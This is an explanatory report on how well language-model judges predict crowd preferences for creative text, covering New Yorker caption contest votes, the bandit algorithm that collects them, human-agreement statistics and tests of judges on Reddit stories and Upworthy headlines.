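# Can language models reproduce crowd preferences for creative text?

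## The caption contest, crowd votes and language models as judges

The New Yorker magazine runs a contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon and other readers rate them. One cartoon shows two people talking over wine in a restaurant, one of them in a suit of armor. "This is not what I expected when you said you were middle aged" finished among the ten highest-rated captions. "Sorry. It's laundry day" finished between 1,000th and 1,009th. Both appear in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, in a question where the model must pick the funniest of ten captions. More often, researchers show a model just two captions, one that the crowd ranked high and one that it ranked low, and check whether the model picks the higher-ranked one.

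A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. It becomes an LLM judge when someone gives it several texts and asks which is better, or gives it one text and asks for a score. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, tried out versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in this role. Their prompt told the model that it was a judge for the caption contest and then set out five solved examples from other weeks, each with a cartoon, two captions marked A and B, and the right answer. A further cartoon came without an answer, and the model had to reply with a single letter. (A judge that gets instructions but no solved examples, and no training on the votes, is a zero-shot judge.)

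Some of these judges received the drawing. Others received only two written descriptions, one of the scene and one of what is odd about it, such as a medieval knight leading a line of businessmen. Readers see the drawing, so a judge that works from text can go wrong because the descriptions leave out a detail the joke depends on.

People use LLM judges mostly because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. Zhang and colleagues paid recruited people about $600 for judgments, at $12 an hour, and paid OpenAI about $5 in fees for each figure they obtained from a GPT-4 judge. *HumorGen* (2026), a study of how to train models to write jokes, used a judge built on Meta's Llama for 41,976 comparisons, while three human evaluators supplied 180 judgments in total. The *HumorRank* (2026) leaderboard ranks joke-writing models by an LLM judge's verdicts on pairs of jokes, using a statistical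 method called Bradley–Terry to turn the wins and losses into one strength rating per model.

New captions also have no votes, and collecting a few hundred ratings for each one is rarely practical. Researchers therefore test a judge on captions that already have votes, then use it on captions that nobody has rated. The test supports this extrapolation only to the extent that the new captions resemble the old ones.

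The usual check is ranking accuracy:

$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the judge picks the higher-ranked text}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

A judge that guesses between two captions will be right 50% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues used 200 comparisons for their LLM judges, so a guesser's score would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 200}$). A judge needs to score roughly 57%, two standard errors above 50%, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

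The figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers draw. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two sets. One matched captions in the top ten against captions in places 1,000 to 1,009. These are the same tiers as in the restaurant example, and GPT-4 models from 2024 were right about two times in three on them. The other set matched places 30 to 39 against places 300 to 309, a much closer comparison. A ranking accuracy quoted without its tiers is hard to interpret, because the same judge can look good on one set and poor on the other.

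### How ratings become a ranking

The contest began in 2005. Before the crowd helped sort the entries, a staff member spent about eight hours a week going through some 5,000 submissions, according to WPR's *How a UW-Madison professor's algorithm helps find The New Yorker's cartoon caption*. The current system comes from Robert Nowak, a professor of engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and has run the contest since November 2015, according to the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *High Tech Humor*.

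Under this system, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the magazine's editors first remove captions that are not humorous, are offensive or contain personal information. Visitors to a public web page then see the cartoon with one of the remaining captions under it and choose "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", which count as 1, 2 and 3. Each caption's average rating determines its rank, from first to several thousandth, and researchers test their judges against this ranking as the crowd preference. More generally, a crowd preference is many readers' combined verdict on a text, whether an average rating, a rank or a count of votes.

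The top caption on this list does not necessarily win the magazine's contest. Rachel Aster Perlman, the deputy cartoon editor, explained the later stages in a New Yorker newsletter interview that the blog post *New Yorker Yacks and Yucks* reproduces. She and the cartoon editor, Emma Allen, consider the top hundred or so captions in the readers' ranking when they choose three finalists, and readers then vote for the winner. The research data come from the first round of public voting, before the editors choose the finalists.

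Captions do not all get the same number of ratings in that round. With thousands of captions and a few days of voting, an equal split would put most of the ratings on jokes that have no chance of winning. Nowak's system treats the problem as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who learns about a machine only by playing it. Here each caption is a machine and each rating is a payout. The software uses only the ratings, not the words of the captions.

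The rule that Zhang and colleagues give is a version of the upper confidence bound. For each caption, take the average rating so far and add a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the caption has few ratings and shrinks as more arrive. Then show the caption with the highest total:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x \left( \hat{\mu}_x + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln\left(4 N_x^2\right)}{N_x}} \right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the caption to show next, $\hat{\mu}_x$ is the average rating of caption $x$ and $N_x$ is the number of ratings it has. The bonus is about 1.09 after 10 ratings, 0.49 after 85 and 0.19 after 821. Suppose one caption averages 1.8 after 821 ratings, for a total of 1.99. Another averages 1.2 after 10 ratings, for a total of 2.29, and is shown next because it might still turn out to be good. If it still averages 1.2 after 85 ratings, its total drops to 1.69 and the caption averaging 1.8 is shown instead.

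The live contest changed its formula over time. NextML's data documentation, *Crowdsourcing interface*, lists one adaptive algorithm for the earlier contests and another for the later ones. The later algorithm comes from *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017), co-written by the magazine's former cartoon editor, Bob Mankoff. Many captions get almost nothing but the lowest rating, and when ratings vary so little, fewer are needed to estimate the average. The algorithm can therefore stop collecting ratings for those captions sooner. In contest 540, however, the system did not adapt to the votes, and in contest 560 it asked visitors about originality as well as funniness. A researcher who pools all the contests is mixing slightly different procedures, though the exceptions are few.

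### What the votes can and cannot pin down

The data that Zhang and colleagues released in 2024 cover 365 contests, numbered 530 to 895, with about 2.2 million captions and 284,183,913 ratings. The average contest has 6,044 captions and close to 780,000 ratings, but the number of ratings per contest ranges from 31,173 to more than 2.2 million.

Most captions do badly. The average rating is 1.214 on a scale from 1 to 3, so at least 78% of the ratings for a typical caption must be "unfunny". Perlman jokes that this is because "people are cruel and self-serving", and there may be some truth in that, since people who enter the contest can rate their rivals. Even the top ten captions average only 1.824, a little below "somewhat funny". A caption can therefore rank high without most readers finding it very funny.

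The adaptive rule gives the top captions far more ratings than the rest. Captions in the top 5% average 821 ratings, and those in the bottom half average around 85. The captions in between average about 100, as calculated from the contest averages. The likely winners receive 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, according to the conference slides of Zhang and colleagues.

Low and middle ranks are less certain as a result. With 85 ratings and an average near 1.2, the standard error of a caption's average is between 0.04 and 0.07. Thousands of captions have averages just above the minimum of 1, so even a small error can change a caption's rank substantially. If the roughly 3,000 captions in the bottom half of a contest were spread evenly over 0.2 of a rating point, an error of 0.05 would move a caption by about 750 places. The real spread differs between contests, so 750 is only an illustration, but the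 difference between place 3,000 and place 3,500 is probably very weak evidence of which caption readers prefer. A caption whose first few raters happen to dislike it is also shown less often afterward, so it has fewer chances to recover.

This uncertainty does little harm to the standard test. A caption ranked 1,000th might belong several hundred places away, but the test only requires that it be worse than a caption in the top ten, and the gap between the top-ten average and the overall average is about ten times the standard error just given. The uncertainty matters more when comparing neighbors in the middle of the list. Their order in the crowd ranking may be wrong, so a judge that disagrees with it may be right.

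The votes also reflect the tastes of a specific audience, people who chose to visit a New Yorker web page and rate captions. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. Agreement with the votes is therefore evidence about these readers and this kind of joke. However, people voted for their own reasons, without pay from researchers, and few collections of judgments on creative writing are nearly as large.

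### Three questions that a match with the crowd might answer

Whether a judge "understands humor" involves at least three separate questions: whether it predicts what the crowd prefers, whether it behaves like a typical reader, and whether it recognizes good work. This report is mainly concerned with the first, which ranking accuracy measures directly for a given audience and a given kind of pair. High ranking accuracy does not by itself answer the other two.

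If 60% of readers prefer caption A to caption B, a judge that always answers A predicts the crowd's preference on this pair correctly, but it disagrees with 40% of readers and shows none of the variety of a real sample. A program that faithfully imitated individual readers would answer B 40% of the time, which would lower its ranking accuracy. The first program is the better stand-in for the combined vote, but simulating an audience, including the people who don't laugh, requires the second. Mankoff, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, made a related point about people: "Humans cannot infallibly predict what other humans will find funny."

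Whether a judge recognizes good work depends on whose standard is used, and the caption contest has more than one. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, treated the magazine's editors and the crowd as separate audiences and tested models against each. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made a similar distinction in seven fields, from mathematics to humor. They separated community votes from the decisions of gatekeepers, who accept or reject each submission, and of experts, who pick the best few from a pool. The caption contest has a version of all three: the readers' ratings, the editors' first filter and the editors' choice of finalists.

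Spangher and colleagues also found that, among these kinds of preference, experts' selections were the easiest to predict from written criteria and community votes were the hardest. That gives some reason to expect a judge working from a written list of what makes a caption good to agree more with the editors than with the crowd, although their data did not include the caption contest.

The editors and the crowd sometimes choose different captions. The cartoon in contest 895 showed aliens at a shopping mall. The crowd's favorite caption was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" According to Zhang and colleagues, the editors picked "Oh sure, now you look at a map", which the crowd had placed second. A judge that preferred the death-ray caption would be scored as correct against the crowd's votes but not against the editors' choice.

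## Statistical theory: how far anyone can agree with a crowd

On the easier set of caption pairs, GPT-4 models from 2024 chose correctly about two-thirds of the time. Whether that is a good score depends on how often a person would have picked the same caption. Readers disagree about jokes, so no person or program can agree with all of them, and on some pairs it is impossible to agree with much more than half.

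Suppose 90% of readers prefer text A in one pair, 70% in another and 55% in a third. A judge that always names the majority's choice matches the majority on every pair. It matches individual readers only 71.7% of the time (the average of 90, 70 and 55), and no other judge could match them more often. A reader picked at random also agrees with the majority 71.7% of the time. Two random readers agree with each other less than that. If a share $p$ of readers prefers A, both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$:

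$$P(\text{two readers agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

| Agreement (%) | 90% pair | 70% pair | 55% pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-choice judge with the majority | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One reader with the majority | 90 | 70 | 55 | 71.7 |
| One reader with another reader | 82 | 58 | 50.5 | 63.5 |

A judge can match the majority more often than readers agree with one another and still be worse than an ordinary reader. Suppose a paper reports that its judge matches the majority 68% of the time, while readers agree with one another 63.5% of the time. A single reader would match that same majority 71.7% of the time, slightly more often than the judge. The two reported figures aren't comparable because the judge is compared with a pooled label (one value, such as a majority or median, that stands for several people's ratings), which averages out individual quirks, while each reader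 is compared with another individual reader.

The fair comparison for a model is a held-out human baseline, which measures how well one rater's ratings agree with the pooled ratings of the others.

Pooled labels from small panels are noisy too. When the whole readership splits 55 to 45, the majority of a seven-reader panel will prefer the less popular text 39% of the time. Across the three pairs, even a judge that always picks the text most of the readership prefers would match a seven-reader label only 82.7% of the time, and an eighth reader would match that label 68.6% of the time.

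### How much readers disagree about captions

The 70% and 55% pairs are fairly realistic for captions. For each of 50 cartoons from the New Yorker contest, Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015), in *Humor in Collective Discourse*, gathered captions selected by automatic methods, the editors' three finalists and deliberately unfunny "antijokes". Seven paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each pair and could answer that A was funnier, B was funnier, both were funny or neither was.

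One caption led by four or more votes in 5,594 of the 15,154 pairs, or 36.9%. Seven people flipping coins would produce a lead that large 12.5% of the time, so the workers shared some taste. But in 46.4% of the pairs, the lead was two votes or fewer. Even the contest's official winners finished only 1.78 votes ahead of their opponents on average.

As a rough guide, if every pair split about 70 to 30 and nobody answered "both" or "neither", about a third of pairs would have a lead of four or more. The real splits must vary a lot around 70 to 30. A small lead can also mean that most of the seven workers found neither caption funny, rather than that they had opposed tastes. Few of these pairs were designed to be as uneven as a top-ten caption against one ranked 1,000th, where workers would probably agree more.

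### Krippendorff's alpha

Percentage agreement has a further defect: it is high whenever everyone gives nearly the same answer to everything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would arise if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two readers label five captions. They agree that three are unfunny and one is funny, but disagree about the fifth. Observed disagreement is 1/5, or 0.2. The ten labels include seven "unfunny" and three "funny", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability $2 \times 7 \times 3 / (10 \times 9) = 0.467$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.2/0.467 = 0.57$.

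If both readers instead call four captions unfunny and disagree about the fifth, they still agree on 80% of captions. But only one of the ten labels is now "funny", so chance disagreement is 0.2, the same as the observed disagreement, and alpha drops to 0. Two people who say "unfunny" almost every time would produce the same result without looking at the captions. The contest's ratings are nearly this lopsided, since most of them are "unfunny".

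An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. On ordered scales, a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 3 lowers alpha more than one between 1 and 2. For pairwise choices in which A and B win equally often, raters would disagree about half the time by chance, so the 63.5% agreement in the three-pair example corresponds to an alpha of about 0.27.

Alpha was designed for human raters, and its assumptions fit models poorly. As Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond correlation*, Krippendorff required that raters work from the same instructions, that they be interchangeable, and that nobody know the correct answers. Models tend to repeat their errors more than people do, so agreement between a model's runs is no evidence that its answers are right. In a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, human raters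 had an alpha of 0.04 on the most disputed items, but repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with each other at 0.93.

### Contested items and the apparent lead of the judge

The same data show that a single overall figure can make a judge look better than it is. Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 at which people agreed with each other. But where the human raters were unanimous, the model scored only 0.83 against their 1.00. Its overall figure was as high as theirs because it scored 0.37 on the disputed questions, against their 0.04. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommended reporting results separately by level of human agreement.

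That still leaves the judge facing a pooled label while the humans face each other. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) address this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, published in November. They reanalyzed three sets of software texts: 1,163 summaries of computer code with three ratings each, 400 commit messages with six, and 124 code snippets that nine students had rated for readability. (A commit message is a programmer's note on what a change to the code does and why.)

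Their procedure first sorts the items by human consensus. For commit messages, consensus is high if all six raters gave the same score, partial if the highest and lowest scores differ by one point, and low if they differ by two or more. Half of the messages had low consensus when raters scored how well a message explained the reason for a change.

The held-out baseline compares each rater with the median of the other raters, and the resulting pairs of scores give one alpha for humans. The judge is compared with the median of the full panel. The two targets are now similarly smooth, although the judge's includes one more person.

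A subtler problem remains, because the researchers chose the contested items based on disagreement among the same raters whose agreement they measured. Some of that disagreement is due to chance, such as a careless score or a misread message. Selecting for it lowers these raters' measured agreement with one another, but not an outsider's agreement with them. As an extreme example, suppose we keep only the caption pairs on which two readers disagreed. The readers now agree with each other 0% of the time, while a coin flip always agrees with one of them, for an average of 50%. The coin therefore appears to beat human agreement even though its choices are random.

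He and colleagues used two controls for this. The first splits the six commit-message raters into two groups of three. One group determines which items are contested, and the other supplies the labels and the human baseline. They averaged the result over all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group. In the second control, one rater plays the judge, and the remaining raters determine both the contested items and the labels. If the human "judge" also appears to beat the panel, the lead comes from how the items were selected and is not evidence of anything special about the model.

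On contested commit messages, GPT-4 reached an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label for how well a message explained the reason for a change. The raters agreed with one another at only 0.40, so the model appeared to lead by more than 0.2. But a held-out human scored 0.57 on the same items, which reduced the lead to 0.06, no longer statistically significant. The lead fell to 0.03 with separate groups of raters for sorting and scoring. Without pooling, GPT-4 still agreed with individual raters more than they agreed with each other, by 0.07.

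For the code summaries, the held-out baseline alone did not remove GPT-4 Turbo's lead. On contested judgments of whether a summary covered the code's content, the model still led the humans by 0.43 after matching. There was little smoothing to match, because holding out one of three raters leaves only two. But when a person served as the judge, that person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items. Selection can therefore account for the model's apparent superiority.

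Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons. The shortfall ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 and was not statistically significant for readability. He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, since superseded, with the original studies' prompts. None was consistently better than the older judges. Some systems that combine several model calls did score above the held-out human. CodeVisionary, for example, scored 0.52 on readability against the human's 0.40, but raters agreed so little on that measure that the ranking of judges is unreliable.

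All of these data concern software texts. The method also applies to captions and stories, because the arithmetic of pooling and selection does not depend on what people are rating. The numbers do not transfer, because a model might be better or worse at predicting reactions to a joke than to a commit message, and magazine readers might be much more divided than six programmers.

### Seeing different qualities or weighing them differently

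Two readers might disagree about which of two captions is better because they notice different things, or because they notice the same things and care about them differently. For example, both might see that one caption is cleverer and the other fits the drawing better, but one reader cares more about cleverness and the other about fit. A judge would need different improvements in the two cases.

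Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *JudgeProfile*, using 50,013 pairs of chatbot responses. They had 21 LLM judges pick an overall winner for each pair and say which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity or insight. Nineteen of the judges had no severe position bias (a tendency to favor an option because of where it appears in the prompt). When two of these 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, but all 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found the other more insightful.

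People showed a similar pattern in a much smaller test. Seven raters looked at 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute by fitting a logistic regression that predicted the judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The weights were stable for a given judge across different halves of the data but differed considerably between judges. The researchers then kept the attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights from reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. For these data, part of a judge's disagreement with a reference comes from how it weights the attributes, which can be adjusted without retraining the model.

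I would not conclude that disagreement is mostly about weights, however, for two reasons in the data.

The 85.9% covers only comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places, so it leaves out the ambiguous ones. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. For captions, the most important attribute is presumably whether the joke works, and readers may well perceive that differently. Nobody in this study rated jokes for a magazine audience, so it leaves the question open for humor.

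### When several answers are defensible

A single reader may also find two answers equally reasonable. For example, someone who likes two captions equally must still choose one when asked which is funnier. Forced choices alone therefore can't show whether a 55–45 split comes from two camps with firm and opposite tastes or from a crowd that likes both captions and chooses almost at random.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same forced choices. Their preferred remedy is to add an option such as "tie" and define exactly when to use it. If that is impossible, raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For each answer, the researcher then compares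 the share of people who marked it with the share of the judge's repeated runs that did, and picks the judge with the smallest mean squared difference between the two.

Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models of the GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 generation, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen this way. That figure is partly simulated because the existing data contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which a person who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. Their model also assumes that raters who find more than one answer acceptable choose between them in a similar way, and it covers only scales with separate options, not continuous scores.

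The four options that Radev and colleagues gave their workers partly provide this remedy, because one of them was "both are funny". The contest's ratings also let a visitor rate two captions as equally funny. A researcher who converts the average ratings into a single winner per pair discards that information.

### Tests for replacing a human rater

A held-out baseline shows how a judge compares with people, but it does not say how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rule for deciding. It sets aside one rater at a time and computes two shares: the share of items on which the judge agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as the absent rater does, and the share on which the absent rater agrees with them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count toward both. The judge wins against rater $j$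 if a significance test supports

$$\rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge. The suggested values are 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than a person.

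The test needs at least three raters and at least 30 items per rater, though Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. It also assumes that the raters' consensus is worth matching. A researcher could make a poor judge look good by recruiting careless raters, so any report of the result should include how well the raters agreed with one another.

One of their examples shows the problem from the three-pair arithmetic in real data. Experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations and agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o won against none of the three experts, even though it matched their majority 68% of the time, which looks like human-level judgment. The data are noisy because each comparison had only about two expert verdicts on average.

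Calderon and colleagues also proved that the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority vote. If the absent rater voted with the majority, the judge ties with that rater. If not, the judge agrees with more of the remaining raters than the absent rater does. A judge therefore scores better on this test by matching the consensus than by imitating individual readers.

The caption contest does not fit this test, because different visitors rate different captions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the need for a fixed panel. Their procedure draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one of them at random with the judge's rating, and compares alpha for the mixed trio with alpha for the all-human trio. It repeats this many times on resampled items. The judge passes if the following holds in at least about 95% of the repetitions:

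$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{human}} + 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}}) > 0$$

The judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. The test needs at least three ratings per item, and about 100 items are often enough. Because the allowance grows as people agree less, a judge that answers at random can pass once human alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which for evenly balanced pairs means two readers agree about 60% of the time. Most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs, largely images, video and speech, had a human alpha below 0.2.

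When prompted to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. With each judge's best prompt, that rose to 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets with at least one kind of prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. No judge passed on a persuasiveness data set under the standard prompt, even though human alpha there was 0.31.

Agreement on captions might not reach the 0.2 threshold. If the pairs in Radev and colleagues' experiment had all split about 70 to 30, two workers would have agreed 58% of the time, for an alpha of 0.16. Collecting more ratings per caption would not raise alpha, which measures how well individuals agree, but it would make the average rating more precise. A crowd ranking built on hundreds of votes per caption can therefore be a reliable target for a judge even when any two voters often disagree.

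## Tests against votes the public had already cast

Testing a judge takes little effort once the public has voted on a set of texts. The pairwise test used for captions also works for stories with Reddit upvotes and headlines with click counts. But the researcher did not run the vote. The voters chose to take part and may have had motives unrelated to quality, and the winning texts were often on the public web before anyone trained the judge.

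### Pairs of captions

Before LLM judges existed, Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff (2015), in *Inside Jokes*, built a program to pick the funnier of two New Yorker captions. Contest entrants often come up with the same joke independently. For a cartoon of a car with animal legs, 1,096 people (17% of the entrants) submitted a caption about the car being a "hybrid". When both captions made the same joke, the program compared only their wording, such as how common the words were, how easy the caption was to read and how late the joke came. It was right 69% of the time on these pairs, and 64% of the time on any two captions.

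The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, not the contest's voters. The workers sorted captions from funniest to least funny, and the researchers kept a pair of captions making the same joke only if at least 80% of the workers agreed on their order. Only 35% of the pairs met that standard. The result is still a useful reference point because a program with no understanding of the joke got more than two-thirds of those pairs right.

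The quality-ranking task in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* uses the contest's results. Each question pairs a strong caption with a weaker one for the same cartoon. The strong caption is either one of the editors' three finalists or one of the crowd's top five that the editors did not choose. The weaker caption comes from the middle third of the crowd's ratings. Older contests had no ratings, so the researchers trained a model to filter out their obviously poor entries.

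| Who or what chose | Crowd favorites (%) | Editors' finalists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three people who saw the cartoon | 83.7 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 with five solved examples | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3 trained on other contests | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| T5 trained on other contests, captions only | 59.4 | 64.5 |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the GPT models read human-written descriptions of the cartoons. The three people were two of the researchers and someone familiar with the project. They gave about 300 ranking answers in total, so their scores have standard errors of perhaps 3 to 4 points. That much error could explain GPT-4's small lead on the editors' finalists, but not its larger shortfall on the crowd's favorites.

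The most informative result is in the last row, where T5, an older Google language model, picked the editors' finalists about as well as the people did without being told what was in the cartoon. It had presumably learned what a finalist tends to sound like.

Zhang and colleagues took a pair of captions from each of 200 contests, one from the top ten and one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o picked the higher-ranked caption 65% to 67% of the time when given a description of the cartoon, and 60.5% to 61% when given the drawing. Recruited workers scored 61.7% with a description and 60.8% with the drawing. The standard errors are all about 3.4 points.

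All of these scores are clearly better than guessing, but they are hard to rank reliably. The best of the six model setups led the workers by 5 to 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.8 points if the two sets of answers are independent. Picking the best of six setups also tends to exaggerate the lead.

Oddly, the models did no better with the drawing. They may have misread it, so Zhang and colleagues gave the vision version of GPT-4 Turbo a written description along with either the cartoon or a blank image. It scored 60.5% with the cartoon and 61.5% with the blank image, so misreading is unlikely to be the main problem, though the difference between these scores is within sampling error.

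*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest published scores on these tasks. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, chose correctly 69.1% of the time between a top-ten caption and one ranked 1,000th to 1,009th. The study's 21 non-experts were correct 54.7% of the time. No comparable figures appear to exist for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much better they predict the caption vote, if at all.

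### Why beating a worker is not a better sense of humor

A model that clearly beat the workers still wouldn't have shown a better sense of humor, partly because the workers and the models had different tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked workers to select the funniest caption. They did not ask them to predict what the New Yorker's voters preferred and gave them no solved examples, whereas GPT-4 saw five pairs with the crowd's answers. A worker who prefers the caption in 1,004th place and selects it has followed the instructions but still gets the pair wrong.

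A judge could beat such workers by learning a few of this crowd's habits, such as a liking for short captions, without understanding the jokes. The T5 result suggests that a program can predict the crowd's preferences fairly well from such cues.

Human scores also vary between studies. People scored 83.7% on the crowd's favorites in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, about 61% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 54.7% in Vural and colleagues'. Some of this variation is due to the pairs. In a contest with 6,000 captions, the middle third runs from about 2,000th to 4,000th place, which is further from the top than 1,000th. But the last two studies used the same ranks, so differences in the people or their effort probably matter too.

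None of this matters much to someone who only wants to predict the vote. A model that is right as often as one worker can replace that worker at a much lower price, but it is less clear that it can replace a panel. If every pair splits 62 to 38, the majority of five independent workers will pick the higher-rated caption about 72% of the time. Running one model five times would help less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

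### Reddit upvotes and LitBench

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for short stories. The stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories, which readers can upvote. Raw upvote counts are a poor guide to which of two stories readers prefer, so the researchers applied several filters.

The researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, because a few votes are weak evidence of what readers prefer. They also dropped stories under 50 words, which are mostly too short to be fiction, and very long ones. They then removed near-ties by keeping only pairs in which the losing story had at least 25% fewer upvotes than the winner.

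A story posted earlier has longer to collect votes, so it may win without being better. The researchers' next filter therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser.

Finally, the researchers removed pairs until the longer story won half the time. In the pairs left after the earlier steps, it had won 65.25% of the time, so a program that always chose the longer story would have got that score. After balancing, the same program would score 50%.

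Fein and colleagues tested the last two filters by training a small judge on data prepared without them. The judge's accuracy on the finished test leveled off at 65% without the rule on posting times and at 70% without length balancing. In the second case, the judge mostly chose the longer story.

The resulting test set has 2,480 pairs made from 3,543 stories, which average 550 words. Some labels are still noisy, because many losing stories have close to the minimum of 10 upvotes and a winner needs only 14 to beat a story with 10. If 24 people each upvoted one of two equally good stories at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur about 54% of the time. The labels on such pairs are close to random, which lowers the best score any judge could reach.

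Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the zero-shot judges, at 73.1%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 70.2%. Fein and colleagues report scores of 56% to 60% for small open models, including 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Every judge saw each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias. With 2,480 pairs, the standard error is about 0.9 points, though the true error is somewhat larger because many stories appear in more than one pair. The gap between the large and small models is real, but the order of the top few is less certain. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of judges trained with human critiques, was still using these pairs in October 2026 and mentions repeated comparisons in its description of the test set.

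The researchers wrote six prompts, and in three of them they asked the judge to predict which story would get more Reddit upvotes. For each family of models, they used the prompt that worked best on 500 pairs from the training data. This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but the 73% figure therefore partly reflects how well a model can predict Reddit users' taste, rather than how well it can assess a story on its merits.

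Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so it is unknown whether a typical reader would do better or worse than 73%. Their study with 46 recruited readers used stories written by GPT models. An ordinary reader might do worse, since individual readers often disagree with the majority. Careful readers who know the forum might do much better, as the three people did on the crowd's favorite captions.

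Upvotes also reflect more than the quality of the writing. A voter does not have to compare the two stories and may never have seen the losing one. Fein and colleagues cite research suggesting that people upvote partly for personal and social reasons, including altruism. They also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. Readers of literary fiction might not value those as highly as this forum's voters do.

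### Headlines and randomized exposure

Headline tests control better for differences in exposure. Upworthy, a US news site, wrote several headlines for the same article and showed each visitor one of them. According to *LOLA* (2024), a study of algorithms for running such tests, every version had the same chance of appearing, and visitors saw the headline, sometimes with an image, but not the article. An earlier posting time or a better spot on the page therefore can't explain why one headline got a higher share of clicks than another.

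In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, on 2,892 pairs of these headlines from 2014 and 2015. Both headlines in a pair had the same article, image and lead paragraph. Opus picked the one with the higher click rate 72.1% of the time.

Much simpler programs did about as well. A classifier that weighs individual words and two-word phrases, trained on 4,928 earlier pairs, scored 69.4%. Another that uses numerical summaries of each headline's meaning beat Opus by 2.6 points. The comparison somewhat favors these programs because they had learned from past clicks and Opus had not. But solved examples did not help Claude Sonnet 5.5 much. It scored 71.2% with the ten most similar pairs from the training data in its prompt.

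A small model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 86.5% after training on the click data. This suggests that the headlines contain much more information for predicting clicks than Opus used, and that noise in the clicks is not the main cause of Opus's errors.

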